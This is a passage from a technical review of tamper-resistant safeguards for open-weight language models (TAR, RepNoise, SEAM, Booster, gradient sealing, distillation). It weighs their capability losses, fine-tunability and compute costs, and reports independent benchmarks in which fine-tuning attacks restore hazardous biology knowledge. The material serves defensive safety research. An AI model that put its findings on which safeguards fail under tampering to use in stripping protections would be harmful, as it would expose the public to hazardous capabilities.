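People download open-weight models partly to adapt them by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, so a defence against that may make legitimate adaptation harder. Most published experiments find that protected models learn tasks far from the restricted subject about as well as unprotected ones. Few experiments cover tasks close to that subject, where TAR's developers expect problems.

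### What a fair test needs

Standard capability tests don't measure whether a protected model can still be fine-tuned for legitimate uses, because they test the model before anyone trains it further. SpecDef, for example, left MMLU scores unchanged but made all later training fail.

A fair test compares the protected model with an unprotected one fine-tuned on the same data. Suppose a safeguard lowers a model's score in law from 70 to 60, and fine-tuning on legal texts then raises it to 66. If the same training would have raised the unprotected model's score to 73, the protected model is 7 points worse, and much of its 6-point gain may be recovery of knowledge that the safeguard had suppressed rather than new learning.

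The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, also has to be realistic. At a very low rate the model barely changes, so a conflict between the safeguard and the new training may never appear. Testers should try several tasks, including some near the restricted subject, since conflict should in theory be greatest where harmless data resemble harmful data. They should also check how much of the safeguard remains after fine-tuning, because users often publish their adapted models, and anyone who downloads one gets only the remaining protection.

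### Economics tests of TAR and gradient sealing

Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two of their TAR models on economics texts and tested them on the high-school macroeconomics and microeconomics questions in MMLU. Accuracy rose from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent for the biosecurity model and from 58.6 to 62.8 per cent for the chemical one. The fine-tuning restored little hazardous knowledge, as accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose from 28.1 to 30.1 per cent and accuracy on the chemistry questions fell from 28.4 to 27.5 per cent.

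The improvement in economics shows that TAR does not block all further learning, but without an unprotected control, the experiment cannot show whether a TAR model learns as well as an unprotected one. TAR had already lowered these models' average scores on retained MMLU subjects by about 12 points, so some of the improvement may be recovery from that loss. The experiment also used a learning rate of only 2 × 10⁻⁶ and covered a single subject with little connection to either hazard.

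Li and colleagues ran a similar test with controls in their work on gradient sealing, a method for stopping a model from acquiring one chosen capability. They first fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material and note which internal channels become more active. They then train the original model so that those channels receive strongly negative inputs when it reads such material. The channels' activation function is almost flat for such inputs, so little gradient passes through, and later fine-tuning on similar material should change the weights that feed them less.

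The table shows accuracy in the same two economics subjects before and after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, five times the rate in the TAR test.

| Model | Safeguard | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | TAR, biosecurity | 59.7 | 64.7 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | TAR, chemical security | 58.6 | 62.8 | +4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 62.7 | 63.8 | +1.1 |
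| Llama-3.2-3B | Gradient sealing | 60.9 | 63.6 | +2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 44.7 | 45.0 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Gradient sealing | 43.5 | 44.6 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | None | 65.2 | 64.4 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Gradient sealing | 66.0 | 64.1 | −1.9 |

The protected Llama-3.2-3B improved by more than twice as much as its unprotected control, but only because it started lower, and it still finished slightly behind. Fine-tuning made both Qwen models worse. The unprotected model lost 0.8 points and the protected one lost 1.9, so the training data could account for about two-fifths of the protected model's loss. After fine-tuning, each protected model was within half a point of its control.

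TAR's gains look less impressive beside these figures. After fine-tuning, the two protected 8-billion-parameter models scored about the same as an unprotected 3-billion-parameter model. The two teams may have worded their prompts differently, which can move MMLU scores by several points. Still, the comparison suggests the TAR models remained well short of what an unprotected Llama-3-8B could do.

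The test of gradient sealing was easy in one respect, because the forbidden material was facts about 20 invented authors, which have nothing to do with economics. Li and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. On Qwen3.5-2B, sealing lowered the average slope of the selected channels by 23 to 24 per cent on text about the forbidden authors and by 11 per cent on text about other authors. Sealing therefore also affects harmless text on similar subjects, and fine-tuning on material close to the forbidden subject might be slower.

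The safeguard on Qwen3.5-2B survived the economics training. When the team then fine-tuned the model on the forbidden facts, it reproduced 5.1 per cent of an answer on average, compared with 6.5 per cent for the unprotected model. Without the economics training, the figures were 5.4 and 6.9 per cent. The safeguard's benefit was small in both cases because this model learned little of the forbidden material even without protection.

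### RepNoise on five harmless tasks

The RepNoise experiments come closer to a fair test. Rosati and colleagues chose five tasks that turn structured data, such as a weather record, into sentences. Llama-2-7B-chat does these tasks badly without training and much better with it, so a loss of the ability to learn would be easy to see. They trained a protected and an unprotected copy for one pass through each dataset at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, 40 times the rate in the TAR test. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures an answer's word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

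| Task | Unprotected, before | Unprotected, after | RepNoise, before | RepNoise, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViGGO | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| E2E NLG | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| DART | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| CACAPO | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| ConvWeather | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The final scores are nearly identical, which is good evidence that models protected with RepNoise can still learn distant tasks. The trainability condition set by RepNoise's inventors also requires the protected model to learn in about as many steps as the unprotected one. The final scores can't fully establish this, since both models might have stopped improving well before the end of the data. ROUGE-1 could also miss factual errors in sentences that use the right words.

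Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakened the RepNoise safeguard, though it did not by itself make either the protected or the unprotected model more harmful. The protected model's harmfulness score reached 0.27 after fine-tuning on the harmless CACAPO dataset and then on harmful data, compared with 0.08 after fine-tuning on harmful data alone. The unprotected model scored 0.67 after both steps. A company that adapts a RepNoise model and publishes the result may therefore unknowingly release a model with a weaker safeguard.

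### Methods built for fine-tuning services

Several other methods were developed for a different setting, in which a company fine-tunes a model on data that customers upload and keeps the weights on its own servers. These methods aim to prevent a few harmful examples in an upload from undoing the model's refusals. They change the model only before the company fine-tunes it on the customer's data, so a developer could also apply them before an open-weight release.

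*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) looks for the small disturbance to the model's activations that most damages its safe answers, then trains the model to give those answers despite it. Disturbing every layer uses a lot of memory, so *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) introduced T-Vaccine, which disturbs only selected layers. That could also leave more of the model free to learn new tasks.

Booster makes harmful examples less effective as training data. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, minimise

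total loss = safety loss + λ × (harmful loss now − harmful loss after one simulated harmful step)

where the safety loss is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and the harmful loss is low when it predicts harmful answers well. If one step would lower the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.4, the penalty is 0.6λ. If the step would lower it only to 2.9, the penalty is 0.1λ. Nothing in the formula directly protects harmless learning, so any interference has to show up in tests.

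The papers that introduced these methods report very little loss of performance. Vaccine lowered performance on customers' tasks by at most 1.8 per cent when the uploaded data contained harmful examples. Booster reports the same level of accuracy as other defences on sentiment classification, news classification, school mathematics and general instructions, in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the PATCHER experiments, however, models protected with Booster scored below chance on MMLU. The difference suggests that the loss depends heavily on how researchers set the method up.

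A small loss of usefulness is also less impressive when the protection is weak. In most of the harmful fine-tuning tests by Rosati and colleagues, the Vaccine model became about as harmful as the unprotected one. In the service setting, the company also chooses the learning rate and the length of training. Users of open weights choose their own, so they may run into conflicts that the company's settings would have avoided.

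### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed that a model should be so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would do as well to start from scratch. They measure a model's advantage on a task as

advantage = best score after fine-tuning this model − best score after fine-tuning a random one

where both models train on the same small dataset. For the harmful task the advantage should be zero or less, while for legitimate tasks it should stay as large as before.

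The experiment with the MLAC method used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The aim was to stop the model from learning to identify a person's gender while still letting it identify their profession. The protected model identified gender about as well as a randomly initialised model. After fine-tuning on a few examples, it identified professions better than the ordinary BERT-tiny.

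The second result makes the method look better than it is, as Henderson and colleagues acknowledge, because MLAC had already trained the model to identify professions. The experiment shows that a model can resist one task and readily learn another when the developer knows both in advance. Developers of open-weight models can't know every task that users will want to fine-tune the models for. The team left fine-tunability on a wider range of tasks to future work.

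SEAM, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the safeguard with opposed gradients behind the earlier toy calculation. It is meant to leave an attacker with a useless model. The training objective is

total loss = unlearning loss + α × refusal loss + β × cos(harmful gradient, benign gradient)

The unlearning loss makes harmful answers harder to learn, and the refusal loss trains the model to decline harmful requests. The last term is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which reaches its minimum of −1 when they point in opposite directions.

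Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four harmless tasks with and without the safeguard. The scores are percentages.

| Task | No safeguard | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST2) | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| News topics (AGNEWS) | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 18.8 | 17.3 |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 40.4 | 43.7 |

SEAM did not consistently make these tasks harder to learn. The loss in mathematics was 8 per cent of the original score. This could be chance, but it is worth retesting because sorting reviews and headlines is too easy to reveal a moderate loss.

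The choice of model may also have helped. Before any fine-tuning, SEAM lowered the average score on four capability tests by 0.8 points for Llama-2-7B, 2.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, 3.8 for Llama-3.2-3B and 6.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. People who fine-tune the last three might therefore start with a noticeably weaker model.

### Training data close to the restricted subject

A TAR model that withstands tampering also loses general accuracy, so Tamirisa and colleagues warn that honest users must keep forget-set material out of their fine-tuning data or risk a poor model. They accept that this could make TAR harder to use, but do not say how much forget-set material would cause a problem.

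A vaccine laboratory may be unable to follow the warning. Suppose it fine-tunes the TAR biosecurity model on 10,000 of its own reports about how antibodies block viruses. Much of that model's forget set is ordinary biology, so the reports probably resemble it closely. TAR trained the model to keep its predictions uncertain when fine-tuned on such text, whatever the user's purpose. Filtering out the reports that resemble the forget set would remove the subject the laboratory wants the model to learn.

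One TAR experiment gives an idea of what the laboratory might see. When the team fine-tuned the biosecurity model on hazardous biology text, its prediction loss never fell below 7. A loss of 7 means the next token is about as hard to predict as a choice among 1,100 equally likely options (e⁷ ≈ 1,097). As a rough comparison, the unprotected models in the gradient-sealing tests finished their economics training with losses of 2.2 to 2.5, equivalent to 9 to 12 options. Ordinary virology reports are less hazardous than the test material, so the laboratory's loss would probably be lower, but no published experiment shows by how much. The laboratory could probably fine-tune the model on purchase orders without trouble.

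A toxicology laboratory that fine-tunes a SEAM model faces a different risk, that its data will set off the collapse by accident. SEAM's harmful training data pair dangerous questions with compliant answers. The laboratory's journal articles may not resemble these data, but a log of calls to a poison centre might, because it would pair questions about lethal doses with direct answers.

Two of the SEAM experiments suggest that this is unlikely when only a small part of the data looks harmful. Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into ordinary instructions, up to a fifth of the total. The protected model's average capability score stayed between 50.7 and 52.6, compared with 50.9 beforehand. They did not measure how well the model learned a new task from the mixture, so it could still learn more slowly, as the toy calculation predicts.

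In the other experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on helpful answers to 2,000 OR-Bench prompts, which sound dangerous but are harmless. A user might do this to remove mistaken refusals. The share of safe XSTest prompts refused fell from 16 to 8 per cent for the SEAM model and from 24 to 14 per cent for the unprotected model. Afterwards, the SEAM model still refused 98 per cent of the unsafe prompts, compared with 90 per cent for the unprotected model. The SEAM model's general capability also rose slightly. This is the best available evidence that users can correct a protected model's over-refusal without losing the safeguard.

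This is weaker evidence against accidental collapse because the team used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and trains only a small set of added weights. With LoRA, even entirely harmful data did not cause a full collapse, and average capability stayed between 43.6 and 48.6. The risk of collapse is greater when all of the model's weights are retrained. Prompts that only sound dangerous are also easier to distinguish from harmful ones than an expert's answer about a lethal dose is.

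The collapse can spread beyond the subjects used in training. When the team built the safeguard from seven categories of harm and then fine-tuned the model on seven others, its capability score still fell as low as 26.6. This prevents an attacker from avoiding the safeguard just by choosing a new kind of harm, but it also means that honest users can't be sure of avoiding it by checking the developer's list of forbidden subjects.

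If the model collapsed by accident, the laboratory could download the original again but would lose the time and computing power spent on training. Repairing the collapsed copy is not realistic. When Wang and colleagues retrained a collapsed model on 10,000 examples, its score rose from 24.5 to at most 25.8, far below the original 51.6. A partial decline could do more harm because it is easier to miss. In a milder run on harmful data, the score fell to 42.7 without a collapse. A toxicologist who checked only the model's answers about poisons might not notice that its other answers had become less reliable.

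### Vetted access to an unprotected version

If these problems mainly affect people who work near a restricted subject, a developer could check their identity and give them a model without the safeguard. A vaccine institute with a public record of research is easy to recognise, and most other users would never need the exception. Henderson and colleagues note that releasing a model by agreement requires only one check per user and no servers.

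But a single leaked copy would defeat the safeguard for everyone. Meta distributed its first Llama model to approved applicants, and the weights soon appeared on a file-sharing network. Such leaks were one reason Henderson and colleagues wanted safeguards inside the model. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent with ten recipients and 63 per cent with a hundred.

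A developer could limit the damage by removing only the protection that interferes with a particular user's work. The vaccine institute, for example, might receive a model without the biosecurity safeguard but with the chemical and cybersecurity safeguards intact. Developers would need safeguards that they can combine in one model and remove separately, but the TAR experiments used a different model for each hazard.

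Alternatively, the developer could fine-tune the unprotected model for the laboratory and keep the weights. This would make a leak less likely and let the developer withdraw access after misuse. However, the laboratory would have to send its data to another organisation, and it may have chosen an open-weight model to avoid doing that. Small developers may also be unable to afford the servers and monitoring.

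Vetting works best for large, well-known institutions. A small company, an independent researcher or a university in a country the developer knows little about could face a long wait or a refusal, and such users often depend most on open weights. They might switch to a comparable model without safeguards, as could anyone with harmful intent. Vetted access is therefore a sensible exception for a few laboratories, preferably through a hosted service, but it can't make up for a safeguard that prevents many ordinary biologists and chemists from adapting the model.

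## Independent benchmarks of protected models' capability

Most of the figures so far come from the methods' inventors. Other researchers have since tested many of the same safeguards and often found larger losses. The gap is widest for TAR. Its inventors reported that the biosecurity model lost 12.6 points on MMLU, but independent researchers found that it could barely do school mathematics and often answered basic biology questions with nonsense.

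### What the public TAR models can still do

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the two biosecurity models that the TAR team published, and reported the results in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The second model is a corrected version, which the team trained after removing stray biology material from the retain set. All scores are percentages except those for MT-Bench.

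| Test | No safeguard | TAR, first version | TAR, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Truthful, informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| MT-Bench | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

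The corrected model lost 10.7 points on MMLU, so independent evaluators and the method's developers get roughly similar results when they use the same test. On GSM8K it lost 69.6 points. On MMLU the model only has to choose a letter, but in the other tests it had to write an answer, and its text often became incoherent. In a problem about a woman who sells duck eggs, it began with the right number of eggs and then produced unrelated words and scraps of code.

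A model has more chances to start producing nonsense in a longer answer. If the chance were 5 per cent in each sentence, 95 per cent of one-sentence answers would be free of nonsense, but only 60 per cent of ten-sentence answers would be.

Even these scores overstate TAR's usefulness, because Qi and colleagues ran each test with and without a marker at the start of the text and reported the better result. The corrected model scored 5.3 on MT-Bench and zero in programming with the marker, and 2.3 and 21.1 without it. The marker made little difference to the original Llama model's score on either test. A user of the TAR model would therefore have to change the prompt format between conversation and programming to get the results in the table.

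The team also wrote 100 harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is, and measured the perplexity of the answers. It was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the corrected one. Repetitive nonsense can also have low perplexity, but the published samples leave little doubt that the corrected model was worse. When asked to define enzymes, it replied with fragments of several languages. The stray biology material in the first retain set had probably helped keep ordinary biology answers readable. This is the clearest example so far of entanglement harming users who work on subjects close to the hazardous one.

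TAR also weakened the model's other safeguards. In one general test, the corrected model complied with 32.2 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 22.2 per cent for the original. In another, it complied with 18.8 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent for the original. Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR may have made the model forget some of its earlier refusal training. A developer would probably have to repeat that training after TAR.

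### Eight unlearning methods on one model

Methods other than TAR also lost more capability in outside tests. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows five of them, with MT-Bench on its usual scale and the other scores as percentages. The last column gives the result of the most effective tampering.

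| Safeguard | MMLU | MT-Bench | WMDP biology, before tampering | WMDP biology, after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 7.8 | 70 | 71 |
| Rerouting | 61 | 7.6 | 26 | 66 |
| RepNoise | 59 | 7.1 | 29 | 65 |
| RMU | 59 | 6.8 | 26 | 57 |
| RMU with LAT | 60 | 7.1 | 32 | 64 |
| TAR | 54 | 1.2 | 28 | 36 |

In Che and colleagues' tests, rerouting lowered MMLU scores by 3 points, compared with 0.6 in its developers' tests on the same model. RepNoise lowered them by 5 points, compared with about 1 in its developers' tests on Llama-2. The developers used both methods to block harmful answers, whereas Che and colleagues used them to remove knowledge. Some of the extra loss may be intended, since MMLU includes virology and other biology. Even so, the results support the view that removing knowledge reduces capability more than blocking harmful answers does.

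TAR was the only method that kept hazardous accuracy low after tampering, but its MT-Bench score was close to the bottom of the scale. Che and colleagues combined the two sides in an unlearning score:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP − fall in usefulness) ÷ (original WMDP − chance)

MT-Bench makes up half of usefulness, while MMLU and AGIEval make up a quarter each. With every test on a scale from 0 to 1, the results are:

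- TAR: (0.42 − 0.38) ÷ 0.45 = 0.09
- Rerouting: (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45 = 0.96

MT-Bench accounts for 0.33 of TAR's 0.38 loss of usefulness. If MMLU were the only measure, TAR would score 0.71, so a developer who looked only at MMLU could think the model was moderately weakened when it can hardly hold a conversation. Che and colleagues call TAR's resistance to fine-tuning "unremarkable" because the model was so poor to begin with.

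The study is only partly independent, because its team includes inventors of RepNoise and LAT. Nobody on the team invented TAR or rerouting, so the results for those two methods are better evidence. Findings like these have affected later research. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of safeguards for open-weight models, left TAR out of its comparison, citing garbled text, damage to unrelated abilities and the difficulty of training it.

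### TAR on MMLU and MMLU-Pro

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues ran a harder test, MMLU-Pro, on five protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the original teams had published. The TAR model scored about 18 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent for the unprotected model. The other four models, protected with rerouting, LAT, the contrastive method described earlier, and ReFAT, all scored at least 40 per cent. ReFAT trains a model to withstand the removal of its refusals. TAR's loss of 27 points is too large to be chance, although a loss of a few points could be.

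Part of TAR's loss came from the answer format. The TAR model gave no answer letter in 22 per cent of its responses, often writing out the text of an option instead, and the marking program counted these responses as wrong. Hossain and colleagues put the effect at 8 points in their main text, but when they had a language model regrade the full responses, the score rose by 6 points, from 18 to 24 per cent. On either figure, most of the loss came from wrong answers.

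The two tests also have different chance levels, so a fair comparison has to subtract those first.

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro, original marking | MMLU-Pro, regraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3 | 45 | 45 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 18 | 24 |
| Chance | 25 | 11 | 11 |
| Loss in points | 12.6 | 27 | 21 |
| Loss as a share of the score above chance | 30% | 79% | 62% |

The regraded column is fairer, because the original marking gave the TAR model no credit for correct answers without a letter. After regrading, TAR's loss on MMLU-Pro was about twice its loss on MMLU. Answer format explains roughly a third of the gap between 30 and 79 per cent. Most of the rest probably comes from harder questions and from having to write out the reasoning, which also caused problems in Qi and colleagues' tests.

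Two other differences could contribute to the gap. The MMLU figure leaves out subjects related to biosecurity, while MMLU-Pro includes biology. Hossain and colleagues may also have tested a different model. They compare their result with the biosecurity model's MMLU loss, but their benchmark tests refusals, and the TAR team had published a separate refusal model.

MMLU-Pro is a reasonable guide to several other abilities. Among tampered models that lost at least 10 per cent of their MMLU-Pro score, 79 to 89 per cent also lost that much on each of four tests of conversation, mathematics, programming and following instructions. But changes in MMLU-Pro did not correlate with changes in LAB-Bench, a test of skills used in biology research. The other four safeguards' good MMLU-Pro results are therefore little evidence that they preserve those skills.

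### Default settings on new models

Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, mostly using the settings from each defence's original paper. These settings don't always transfer to a new model, and the two worst results show that a single capability score can be misleading.

T-Vaccine and CTRL, which rewrites its training data into more predictable text, lowered the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46 per cent to 7–9 per cent, slightly below chance.

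The CTRL model kept repeating an answer from one of the worked examples in the prompt. Hossain and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on the same data without CTRL's rewriting, and it also repeated the answer. Without worked examples in the prompt, this second model scored 3 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the CTRL model. The damage therefore came from the choice of data or training settings rather than from the rewriting. On the helpfulness measure that CTRL's inventors used, a protected model did about as well as it had before protection.

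The T-Vaccine model also copied examples, stopped before reaching an answer, or refused harmless questions. Its inventors had measured usefulness only after fine-tuning the model on a particular task. When Hossain and colleagues repeated one of those tests on Llama-2-7B, they got 91.2 per cent accuracy, close to the 92.4 per cent in the original paper. The model can therefore do well after fine-tuning even if it was damaged beforehand. A company that fine-tunes every model before customers use it might never notice the damage. But a developer who releases an open-weight model publishes it before that step, so anyone who downloads it gets the damaged version.

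When Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and a simplified version of TAR on each of the three models, capability losses shrank in five of the six cases. Booster's loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 14 points to 8, and the simplified TAR's loss on Llama-3-8B fell from 13 to 7. Each of these improvements is only about two standard errors, so either could be due to chance, though improvement in five of six cases makes this less likely. They chose the settings that gave the best protection without considering capability, so a developer who optimised for both might reduce the losses further.

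Even after tuning, Booster removed nearly a quarter of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's above-chance performance. No defence in the benchmark withstood the full range of tampering, so the models that lost capability gained only limited protection.

### Capability during fine-tuning

Most tests measure a model before and after tampering. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, also measure it at regular intervals while an attacker fine-tunes it. At each point they calculate

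score = (1 − accuracy on WMDP biology) × average accuracy on three general tests

and then take the average over the whole run. For example, a model that answers 30 per cent of the hazardous questions and 60 per cent of the general ones correctly scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Multiplying the two parts means that a model can't earn a high score by being safe but useless.

TAR scored lowest of 11 models, at 0.145 in the paper's table but 0.161 in its text. LAT scored 0.321, rerouting 0.297 and an unprotected model 0.316. The differences between these last three scores are too small to interpret, because each test had only 100 questions and changing one fine-tuning setting moved the unprotected model's score by 0.022. The base models also differed, since the unprotected model was Llama 3.1 and the protected ones were versions of Llama 3.

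TAR's low score reflects a real collapse in its ability to answer questions. It answered only about 8 per cent of the hazardous questions correctly (an average safety score of 0.917) and averaged 14.4 per cent on the general tests. Random guessing on four-option questions would give 25 per cent on both and a combined score of about 0.19, higher than TAR's. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer to any kind of question, so its high safety score is poor evidence that it lacked hazardous knowledge in particular.

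The combined score mixes damage from the safeguard with damage from the attacker's fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure how much capability the safeguard itself removes. A defender may even welcome the damage from fine-tuning. A self-destructive safeguard would score badly even if it left honest users with a perfect model and attackers with a useless one. TamperTest is more useful for showing when a model fails. A safeguard that lasts through most of an attack demands more effort from the attacker than one that fails at once, and a test at the end would not distinguish them.

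### Narrower claims and milder attacks

Developers of these methods can reply that the benchmarks set too high a standard. Tamirisa and colleagues measure gradual progress by the number and strength of the attacks a safeguard survives. On that view, a safeguard can be worthwhile even if some attack defeats it. Qi and colleagues partly agree, and draw a comparison with the rating of a household safe, which certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They ask developers to state just as precisely which kinds of tampering a safeguard is meant to survive.

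Several defences do better by this standard. For example, Booster, which is meant for fine-tuning services, lowered the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after a mild attack from 0.56 to 0.07 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when its settings were tuned. After a full-strength attack, however, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every setting of either tuned defence. These results are a good argument for using Booster in a fine-tuning service, but a much weaker one for using it on open weights, where attackers aren't limited to mild attacks.

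Accidental damage is a more promising target for open-weight developers, since honest users have no reason to look for a stronger attack. After harmless fine-tuning, the model protected with the contrastive method averaged 0.26 for harmfulness, against 0.35 for the unprotected model, and its MMLU-Pro score before fine-tuning was about the same. Hossain and colleagues called this method, under the name Triplet, a leading defence in their February 2026 abstract, but dropped that description in the later version because the method made almost no difference against deliberate attacks. Two of the method's inventors also helped write the benchmark, so another team should repeat the test, preferably with a check for over-refusal. If the result holds, developers could reduce accidental harm with little or no loss of general capability.

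## Training compute, and filtering pretraining data as an alternative

Training compute is a one-time cost, and it is small for most of the methods described so far. LAT took less than three hours on a single GPU. Methods that rebuild much of the model cost far more. A developer planning a new model can instead leave hazardous text out of the pretraining data.

### Counting passes and counting hours

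A forward pass runs text through a model to get its predictions, and a backward pass calculates the gradient. Sheshadri and colleagues added up both kinds of pass for each method. Disturbing the embeddings took 9 times as many passes as plain refusal training, whether or not it was combined with LAT, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. LAT seems to have added no passes because the trainer searches for the disturbances at all layers together.

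By this count, R2D2 takes 729 times as much compute as LAT, but the team found that it takes only about 36 times as many GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour). The count of passes doesn't account for a GPU's ability to process many texts at once.

Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for each hostile prompt it trains on, while their own methods, which perturb embeddings, need 10 of each. This helps to explain the difference. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the average R2D2 pass takes about two-thirds as much computation as the average pass in their methods. Adjusting for this reduces the gap from 729 times to about 490 times.

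Most of the remaining difference probably comes from parallel processing. R2D2 scores hundreds of alternative wordings at each step of its search, and a GPU can score many of them at once. The steps in the search for a disturbance have to run in sequence, because each starts from the result of the previous one.

Xhonneux and colleagues timed one weight update on a single GPU at 1,567.8 seconds for R2D2 and 3.2 seconds for CAT. Multiplying by the number of updates gives about 871 hours for R2D2 and 42 minutes for CAT, a ratio of more than 1,200 to 1. Sheshadri and colleagues must have used a much faster version or a shorter run, since their R2D2 training finished within 12 hours on eight GPUs. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on software and hardware, though R2D2 needed far more compute in both studies.

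The absolute amounts of compute are modest. R2D2 took twelve hours on eight GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours, so LAT, which used a thirty-sixth of that compute, must have taken less than 2.7. Xhonneux and colleagues tried to save compute by reducing the search in CAPO from ten steps to one. The resulting model was about as robust as with ten steps but slightly less useful.

### An estimate for TAR

TAR needs more compute than LAT because it simulates a whole fine-tuning attack before each change to the protected model. The table shows compute estimates based on the settings that Tamirisa and colleagues used to restrict hazardous knowledge. One gradient computation is a forward and a backward pass on one batch of text.

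| Part of the training | Gradient computations per outer step | Over 750 outer steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attack of 64 steps | 64 | 48,000 |
| Tamper-resistance loss, at every fourth attack step | 16 | 12,000 |
| Retain loss | 1 | 750 |
| Total | 81 | 60,750 |

Each outer step therefore takes about 81 times as much computation as an ordinary training step. The team kept this figure down by measuring the tamper-resistance loss at 16 points along a single 64-step attack. Running a separate attack for each measurement would have required 544 steps in total (4 + 8 + … + 64).

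To turn this multiple into an absolute amount, suppose that every batch contains 64 examples of 256 tokens:

60,750 × 64 × 256 ≈ 1.0 billion tokens

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOPs, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) per parameter for each token. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the total is

6 × 8 billion × 1.0 billion ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

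Tamirisa and colleagues used eight 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs. At 40 per cent of the GPUs' top speed, the run would take about 13 hours, or 106 GPU-hours. The real run was probably slower, because the team had to move data around to save memory. The estimate also assumes that all the text came in pieces of 256 tokens, a length the team gives for only one dataset. Pieces twice as long would roughly double the total.

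TAR multiplies the compute of a fine-tuning run by 81, but the original run was so small that the total is still tiny compared with pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* pretrained its 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, each took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs, so TAR would add about 0.2 per cent. Meta pretrained Llama-3-8B, the model TAR was applied to, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which reduces the share to less than 0.01 per cent.

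### Memory and larger models

Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Ordinary fine-tuning stores about four numbers for every weight: the weight, its gradient and two running averages that help set the size of the next step. During a simulated attack, TAR also has to store the original weight and the accumulated tamper-resistance gradient. At two bytes per number, six numbers for each of 8 billion weights take up 96 gigabytes, which is more than one A100 can hold, even without counting activations.

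Tamirisa and colleagues needed several workarounds even at this size. They split the model across the GPUs and moved the outer loop's running averages to ordinary computer memory before each attack. They added up the tamper-resistance gradients one at a time because keeping the intermediate results from every measurement would have taken too much memory. For the refusal version, they calculated the original model's predictions in advance so they didn't have to keep a second model loaded.

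For a model with 400 billion parameters, the six numbers would fill 4.8 terabytes, or the memory of 60 such GPUs, before any activations. The computation would also grow fifty-fold, to about 5,300 GPU-hours with the same settings. A company that can pretrain such a model has the hardware, and with the same amount of pretraining text, its pretraining compute would grow in proportion, leaving TAR's share of the total unchanged. TAR would be harder for a university group or a small company trying to protect a large model that someone else had trained.

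A developer might change these settings, however. Tamirisa and colleagues found that longer simulated attacks during training produced longer-lasting resistance, which they describe as a way to exchange compute for robustness. Attacks ten times as long would raise the estimate from 0.2 to about 2 per cent of the compute used to pretrain a *Deep Ignorance* model. A developer would also need several runs to find good settings, and twenty runs at the original length would use about 4 per cent. Developers could supply this much compute, but the resulting model would have TAR's capability losses, which extra compute alone may not fix.

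### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. Developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that distillation can also make unlearning much harder to reverse.

Their first experiment shows that unlearning by ordinary fine-tuning is fragile because it can change a model's answers while leaving the knowledge in its weights. They pretrained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions almost perfectly on both languages. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A model trained from random weights to match the same predictions learned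 Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

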